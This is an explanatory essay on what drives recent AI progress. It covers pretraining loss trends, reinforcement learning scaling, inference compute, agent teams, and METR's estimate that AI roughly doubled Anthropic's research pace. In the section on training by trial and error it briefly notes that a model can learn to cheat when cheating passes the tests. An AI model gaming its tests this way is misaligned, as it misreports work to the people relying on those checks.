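One explanation is that OpenAI started making its training runs larger again. If so, its new models would lie on the old scaling curve when plotted against compute, but OpenAI plotted them only against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle the question.

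The scaling law alone is not enough to answer this question, because the result depends on the exponent *k* and on how much of the loss is irreducible. To cut a loss of 0.9 by 0.156 in a year, effective compute would have to grow about 3-fold if *k* is 0.154 and none of the loss is irreducible, which is an ordinary increase. If *k* is 0.063 and half of the loss is irreducible, it would have to grow more than 800-fold, which is not plausible from larger runs alone.

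Companies could also return to larger runs without training a series of entirely new models. Nesov thinks both companies probably continue pretraining existing models, so successive releases can come from the same original model and have steadily lower losses. If OpenAI was mainly catching up after years of working on other kinds of training, its models' loss should soon go back to falling more slowly.

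Better algorithms would lower the loss at the same compute, and should do so on every kind of text. Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence for this explanation, because the company advanced the frontier with fairly small runs in the same year that its loss fell faster. Nesov's threefold multiplier would cut a loss of 0.9 by at most 0.06 if *k* is 0.063, or 0.14 if *k* is 0.154. On METR's fitted line, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break. That multiplier could therefore explain up to half of the fall with the lower *k*, or all of it with the higher one, but Nesov's figure is a guess and doesn't come from OpenAI.

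The test behind OpenAI's chart consists entirely of code, and critics point out that training on more or better code would lower the loss on code more than on other text. Developers do adjust how much code they include, and Raschka expects some future gains to come from such adjustments. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on code, web text and a mixture of other sources. The three losses rose and fell closely together, and using one instead of another made little difference to Ivanov's results. This makes the criticism less persuasive, although OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the developers of these models did.

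The test may also have favoured the newer models. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. If Ord is right, the break should disappear when OpenAI tests the same models on other text.

A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. GPT-4o uses a newer tokenizer than GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.9 per token, for a total of 900. If a newer one splits the file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the average rises to 900/950, or 0.947. That increase of 0.047 would cancel out two years of improvement at the pre-2026 rate.

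The switch came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. It could explain why the loss seemed so flat before the break, and a small change in that earlier rate has a large effect on METR's ratio. If the loss had really been falling by 0.04 a year, the later rate would be about four times as fast instead of seven.

Capability scores give some reason to be cautious about any explanation that involves a sudden improvement in the models. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at the same time as the loss does. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a 5 December note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as many pages of reasoning. OpenAI could have improved this ability while the loss was flat, then improved the loss while this ability grew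 more slowly, so that capability rose steadily throughout.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI resumed work on its pretrained models after a period of concentrating on later training, and that it had better algorithms by then. The sevenfold ratio partly reflects how slowly its models' loss had fallen before, so it is a poor estimate of how much AI progress as a whole has accelerated.

### From loss to agent performance

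A model with a lower loss is usually more capable, but two models with the same loss can differ greatly. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
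| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting code, yet their scores differ by 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Small gaps may mean little because the tests used different settings, as Radar Digital notes, but 22 points is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

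The difference is even clearer in METR's time horizons. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, GPT-4o's horizon was under ten minutes and o3's was about two hours, a more than 12-fold increase with practically no change in loss.

Kaplan therefore describes loss as giving a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A well-pretrained model can do at least a certain amount, and later training can add a lot more. Pachocki may still be right about where the ability comes from, because reinforcement learning may only make use of what a model learned in pretraining. But a loss chart doesn't show how much of that ability developers have already managed to use. It also doesn't show which skills appear at which loss. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted this for OpenAI's models.

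There is also no fixed way to convert loss into hours of work. If an agent's errors per step fell in proportion to its reducible loss, a 15% annual cut would lengthen the tasks it can do by only about 17% a year, but horizons have grown more than threefold a year since 2019. Either a small fall in loss removes a much larger share of the mistakes that ruin long tasks, or most of the growth has other causes. The first explanation is possible because the loss is an average over every token, including the many easy ones that don't affect whether a task succeeds.

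Ivanov's study comes closest to measuring how much of the progress in capability is associated with lower loss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

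At a fixed loss, newer models gained 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall. Improvements that did not show up in the loss therefore account for about 52% of the total gain (interval 35% to 75%), and better pretraining accounts for the other 48% or so.

That 48% combines compute, algorithms and data. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, compute accounts for about 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applies to Ivanov's result, a little under 30% of recent progress would come from training compute and about 20% from better pretraining algorithms, including better data. These shares are rough, because the growth rates come from earlier models and the closed companies may divide their efforts differently. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that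 the share from algorithms is now larger at Anthropic.

The remaining half also has several causes whose effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

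## What do reinforcement learning and longer runs add?

Reinforcement learning trains a model to make good use of a long run, and the run itself requires inference compute. Reinforcement learning and inference compute together probably account for half or more of recent progress. Their contributions are hard to separate because much of what a model learns through reinforcement learning helps only when it can write at length.

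### Training by trial and error

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing bugs. The developer collects thousands of faulty programs, each with tests that a correct version would pass, and repeats these steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
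3. The training software subtracts the task's average score from the score of each attempt. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters, so that text from attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely and text from attempts with a negative advantage becomes less likely.
5. The adjusted model starts on the next tasks.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, usually with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems before each adjustment to the model. An attempt's advantage is its score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero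 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Useful tasks are therefore ones that the model solves only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they stopped using problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. As models improve, developers need a steady supply of harder tasks.

Reinforcement learning suits code and mathematics because a program can score the attempts, whereas nobody could grade millions of business plans. It also doesn't need human examples of good work, so a model can find approaches that its training text does not contain.

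When an agent does the task, an attempt includes every command it runs as well as its final answer. In one attempt, the agent might edit a file and stop without fixing the bug. In another, it might make the same bad edit, run the tests, read the error message and correct the file. Only the second attempt scores, so training makes all its steps more likely, including running the tests and reading the error. A model can thus learn to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes without anyone labelling those habits as good. It can also learn to cheat this way, if cheating gets past the tests.

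The drawback is that the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer for every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write more than 10,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail, which is at most one bit of information and does not indicate which step mattered. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) explains that scoring only the final outcome takes little compute but gives weak feedback, while using another model to score the intermediate steps gives more feedback but takes more compute. Longer tasks make the problem worse, because each attempt takes more computation and still ends in one score.

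### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February.

These models needed surprisingly little extra training. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

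Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* divides the gain from this first step into two parts. The new training gave a notable boost with the same amount of written reasoning, and a much larger one by letting the model make productive use of about 30 times as much. One could credit the second part to inference compute, since the extra tokens cost money each time someone uses the model, or equally to reinforcement learning, since the model could not have used those tokens well without it.

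### How performance grows with training

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what more reinforcement learning buys. They measured the share of problems a model solved, *R*, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve as training compute *C* grew:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. With *B* at 2, close to the value for their best method, a model has made 10% of the gain at a third of *C*mid and 90% at three times *C*mid. At ten times *C*mid it has made 99%, so more training of the same kind adds almost nothing.

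In the study's largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

But the formula holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and the ceiling can change. With one training method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model beat the smaller one's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So when gains level off, developers can often make further progress by changing the model or the training setup.

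The evidence has two gaps. Khatri and colleagues trained models to write a single answer, and they left for future work the kind of tasks agents do, which take many rounds of action. They also measured progress mainly on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, although scores on a separate mathematics competition rose too.

More recent work has not closed these gaps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses Craftax, a survival game for testing learning programs, and finds that the best model size grows as a power law of the training compute. This supports using larger models as training compute grows, but the longest run took 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that a leading language model might take. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that scaling studies of reinforcement learning take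 the starting model as given, so they do not show how better pretraining changes the curve. Its own test uses models that learn chess from human games and then practise by reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning give poor returns?

In October 2025 Ord argued that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently and that the gains available for little compute were nearly over. The argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

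Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, so a line half as steep needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Ord concluded that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold gives the same improvement as increasing inference compute 100-fold. A later chart fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute that covered both o1 and o3.

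Companies could accept such poor returns because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their costs. The table follows Ord's illustration, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase for the last tenfold step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

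The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute, but by the last row a tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind, and that after one more tenfold increase, further scaling would require much more total compute. In a preprint version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he predicted that most further gains would require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

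Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes are based on only a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it cost so little. Epoch AI notes that the method of Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as one of the standard methods.

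If scores can range from 0 to 100%, their formula implies that going from 20% to 80% takes 16^(1/*B*) times as much compute, where *B* sets the slope. Ord's 10,000-fold figure corresponds to a *B* of about 0.3, while a *B* of 2 would require only a fourfold increase. The two increases are not directly comparable, because learning one collection of problems is easier than doing well on a separate exam. Still, the range is so wide that results from two models from the first year of reasoning training can't establish how much compute a given improvement generally takes.

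Epoch AI also disputes that better results must always require longer reasoning. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Developers can train models to reason more concisely, and can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, so some of the reasoning produced in long runs becomes training material for later models.

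OpenAI's 2026 releases support Epoch AI on this point. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index of coding agents, with a third of the tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, where agents operate a computer through its screen, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two models tied on Artificial Analysis' broader index. OpenAI attributes the new model to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning itself has become more efficient.

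### Three ways to spend more on a task

After training a model, developers can still improve its results by letting it reason for longer, giving it several attempts, or having several agents work together.

**Longer reasoning** has the best-documented returns. Ord found that using 100 times as many tokens often raises a score from about 20% to about 80%, so each tenfold increase adds about 30 percentage points in the middle of the range. Some models level off sooner or improve more slowly. Longer reasoning also cannot fully replace training. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference, including many of METR's tasks.

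**More attempts** would help greatly if they were independent. An agent that succeeds half the time would then have a 98% chance (1 − 0.5⁶) of succeeding at least once in six tries. The real gain is smaller, because an agent that fails a task once often fails it every time. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so keeping its best run on each task would have solved only about two-thirds of them. Choosing the best run also requires a way to recognise success. Programmers can use tests for this, but many other kinds of work have no equivalent.

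**More agents** mainly save time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises Ord's analysis of agent teams, or swarms, in his newsletter *Import AI 475* (2026). In that analysis, a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could finish in about half the time.

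Ord expresses this with an exponent *λ*, where multiplying the number of agents by *n* is worth as much as giving one agent *n*^*λ* times as many tokens. In the four-agent case, 4^*λ* is 2, so *λ* is 0.5. Overall, Ord estimates that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens, which puts *λ* between about 0.5 and 0.7. If that held for larger teams, 100 agents would be worth as much as one agent with 10 to 25 times as many tokens, but would use 100 times as many.

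Part of the loss arises because some steps can't start until others are finished. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps linked by these dependencies. If a job has ten steps and each needs the one before it, ten agents take as long as one, but if the steps are all independent, ten agents can finish in a tenth of the time. Debugging often has to be done one step at a time, while many variants of a program can often be tested at once.

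Teams of agents may do better on very long jobs. Ord notes that the usual comparisons stop well before a single agent fills its context window, which holds a million tokens in GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that point the agent must work from a shortened history, so it may gain less from each additional token. Splitting the work among several agents could then become competitive even when all their tokens are counted together.

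An experiment at Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, shows how much the scaffold matters for a team of agents. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin had teams rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. In each team, some agents only planned and divided up the work, while others carried it out. Lin ran an older and a newer scaffold with the same models and time limit, and scored the results with hidden tests. After four hours, the teams in the new scaffold passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and those in the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

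The largest difference was in how often agents made conflicting edits. Agents running Grok 4.5 in the old scaffold made more than 70,000 in under two hours, and Lin stopped the run. In the new scaffold they made fewer than 1,000 in four hours. One change was that a neutral agent resolved each conflict, because the agents involved tended to overwrite each other's work or give up their own. Lin suspects that the teams benefit more from keeping each agent's context small than from working in parallel, since planners never have to read low-level code and workers never have to remember the whole project.

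This is a company's test of its own product on one task, and SQLite has an unusually complete specification. But both scaffolds used the same models, so better models cannot explain the improvement. METR found much smaller effects when it changed scaffolds, though it tested single agents.

It is less clear whether teams can solve problems that one agent never could. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents make work faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Noah Smith, who published the essay, writes in his introduction that many people credit a large team of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. This seems to be a counterexample, but testing it would require giving a single agent the same total number of tokens and seeing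 whether it failed.

### How large is the effect?

Two studies from 2026 help estimate how much of the recent progress comes from later training and longer runs. The first, *Think Fast* (June), measured time horizons for models that had to answer without written reasoning, and found that they double roughly every year. With written reasoning and tools, METR's horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year. If the two rates were comparable, about 30% of the growth on a logarithmic scale would remain without written reasoning, and about 70% would depend on it.

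The result does show that models are improving in a way that longer reasoning cannot explain. Epoch AI has noted similar growth in what models can work out without writing anything down, and does not think reinforcement learning is driving it.

Some of the growth that disappears without written reasoning comes from pretraining, because better pretraining makes each written step more reliable. The other 70% should therefore not all be attributed to reinforcement learning and inference compute. The comparison with agents is also rough, because an agent writes commands and reads their results even when it does no other reasoning.

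The second study, Ivanov's November analysis of open-weight models, avoids part of this problem by comparing models with equal pretraining loss. It estimates that about 52% of progress does not show up in the loss. Ivanov concludes that if developers agreed to cap pretraining loss, as OpenAI has proposed, they could slow progress by about half at most.

The analysis gives no separate figures for reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better material for later training. Its 52% may be too low for the whole period since 2024. The sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the switch to them, when OpenAI's time horizons rose steeply with almost no change in loss.

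However, the figure may be too high for the leading companies. A developer of open-weight models can train on text written by a stronger closed model. This can raise a model's score at the same loss without any new method. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The estimate changed more when he used models from only one company, although 52% stayed within the range of error.

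The two studies use different scales and different models, so averaging 52% and 70% would be meaningless. Both suggest that neither pretraining alone nor what comes after it alone would have been enough to produce the recent pace of improvement.

### Was the faster pace a one-time gain?

If much of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, the speed-up might not last. Companies could multiply reinforcement learning compute tenfold from one model to the next only because they started from almost nothing. Once it takes up a large share of all training compute, it can grow no faster than the total, which has historically grown four- to fivefold a year for leading models. On this view, the doubling time fell to three to four months only temporarily and should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

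Even then, agents would keep their gains. Two years of doubling every 3.6 months gives 6.7 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old rate. Horizons would be about nine times as long as on the old trend, putting them nearly two years ahead of it.

In February 2026, Ord made a milder forecast for the year in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), expecting a bit of a slowdown, though not necessarily much. Ord thought reinforcement learning could be scaled up about tenfold once more before it matched pretraining, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. By Ord's exchange rate, the two increases together would help about as much as using ten times more inference. Ord also thought METR's horizons might keep rising partly because developers were spending more on each run.

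The expected slowdown has not clearly arrived. METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time was about the same as for models from 2024 and 2025, and its assessment of Anthropic suggested a further speed-up there. The longest measured horizon only slightly more than doubled between February and November, but the two figures were measured on different tasks.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations in total, which makes the continued pace of improvement harder to explain by reinforcement learning alone. Ord estimated that pretraining OpenAI's models at the time of o3 took around 10²⁵ operations. Even if Anthropic had used nearly all of a model's compute for reinforcement learning, the total would be only about ten times that of one of those pretraining runs. So Ord was probably right that companies could not keep multiplying reinforcement learning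 compute as they had in 2024 and 2025.

The first reasoning models probably brought a one-time jump, as Epoch AI found in its test for acceleration, but other improvements seem to have kept the pace of progress high after it. Pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, at about the time when the easy gains from reinforcement learning should have been running out. Companies had also been applying reinforcement learning to new kinds of work, according to Epoch AI, and each new kind can bring rapid early gains of its own.

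## Is AI now speeding up its own improvement?

AI probably is speeding up its own improvement, at least at Anthropic. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and in November 2026 they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. They attributed most of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, though the evidence for that cause is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up itself. AI's help would help explain why progress stayed fast in 2026, when the easy gains from reinforcement learning should have been running out.

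### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own test scores for them.

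METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

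The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
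| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval in the second row is wider because the result also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit about equally well. The overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

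Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. But Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster, much as OpenAI's flat years made its later improvement in pretraining loss look faster.

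METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice its old pace. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

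So far, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described early signs that it might soon. In a separate evaluation before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

The size of the speed-up surprised some well-informed people. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In August, Anthropic had said in a public document that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

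The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it if its models progress twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it.

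### More code and more experiments

OpenAI has published more about its researchers' daily work than Anthropic has. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a tenth of its researchers were using more than $7,000 worth. By November some were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

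Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Some agents fail, and people still have to direct them and check their work, so those 3.1 days aren't equivalent to 3.1 days of work by a researcher. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that it had much more compute by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

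Some of the smaller signs are harder to explain by extra compute. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. Agents seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting, although still very little of what they write is high-level planning.

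These figures all measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than activity does. As agents take over the easier work, researchers spend more of their time on what agents can't do, and that work limits the pace. In November, OpenAI added an internal capability index, the OpenAI ECI, to the outputs it tracks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), alongside lines of code and experiments. A capability index measures progress more directly, because a company can write more code and run more experiments without improving its models faster.

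Anthropic's figures for code raise the same problem. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how large the real gain could be, and concluded that if a line of code is worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's total output. For example, in a simple model where coding counts for a third of research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the gain is smaller if agents write longer or worse code than people did.

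People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same workers estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that. In informal emoji polls at Anthropic, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October.

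### A controlled test

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same work. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

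The pilot compares two AI models, so the benefit of using Fable 5 instead of no AI could be much larger. But it covers a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work that suits agents best. METR also counted only active human time. If a researcher has to wait a week for a training run, saving 3.6 hours of work makes little difference to when the project finishes.

### How much faster must researchers be working?

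If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates this speedup in three steps.

The first step uses effective compute, *M* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *M* is the product of all the compute multipliers. Researchers improve only *M*. If *C* grows no faster than before, all the extra growth has to come from *M*. To make overall progress *A* times as fast, researchers must therefore increase *M* faster than before by a factor of

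1 + (*A* − 1)/*s*,

where *s* is the share of normal growth, on a logarithmic scale, that comes from multipliers. If *A* is 2 and *s* is one half, *M* has to grow three times as fast. If *s* is two thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. These values match Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. With the older industry growth rates of 4.5-fold for compute and 2.8-fold for algorithms, *s* is only about 41% and the answer is almost 3.5.

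In the second step, Cotra assumes that the pace at which researchers find multipliers depends on their labour, *L*, and on the compute available for experiments, *X*:

pace = *L*^*a* × *X*^(1 − *a*).

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Cotra gives the two inputs equal weight, so *a* is one half. Doubling the pace then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The estimate of a 4- to 9-fold labour speed-up comes from these figures, and it depends heavily on the weight given to labour.

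| Weight on labour (*a*) | Labour speed-up to double the pace | Labour speed-up to triple the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers try the easiest improvements first, so each new multiplier takes more work than the last. Anthropic has been using up ideas faster than before, so it now needs a larger labour speed-up than it did at the start to keep the same pace. Cotra guesses that this speed-up is now about 10 times, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

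Cotra compares a tenfold labour speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring nine more people for every researcher would achieve less, because large teams lose time to coordination. Greenblatt proposed a similar definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By that definition, AI gives a fourfold speed-up if the company would be equally happy with staff who had no AI but did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were giving a speed-up that large.

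### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The most uncertain number in Cotra's calculation is the overall speed-up it starts from. If multipliers account for half of normal growth and *a* is one half, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times requires a labour speed-up of about 2.6 times, while an overall speed-up of 3 times requires one of 25 times. METR would not have been surprised by either overall speed-up, so its finding is compatible with almost any labour speed-up between about 2.6 and 25 times.

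Cotra also assumes that Anthropic's compute for experiments grew no faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but a company can use more compute for experiments without enlarging its main training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to do this, because compute becomes more valuable when researchers can test more ideas. Suppose researchers find multipliers three times as fast, and the company uses three times as much experimental compute as it otherwise would. With equal weights, the labour speed-up is then 3 times instead of 9.

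Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, and calculates that the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In a simple version of the calculation, labour and experimental compute rise by the same factor, so labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Whether the rest should count as AI's contribution is partly a matter of definition, because the company may have added the compute only because AI could use it. But a limit on research compute would slow progress more in Tadepalli's account than in Cotra's.

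The Cobb–Douglas formula has another built-in assumption, which is that enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. A different formula can remove this. Suppose the pace is

2/(1/*L* + 1/*X*),

with both inputs starting at 1. If *X* stays at 1, a ninefold increase in labour raises the pace only 1.8 times, and no amount of labour can raise it more than 2 times. A tripling would be impossible without more experiments.

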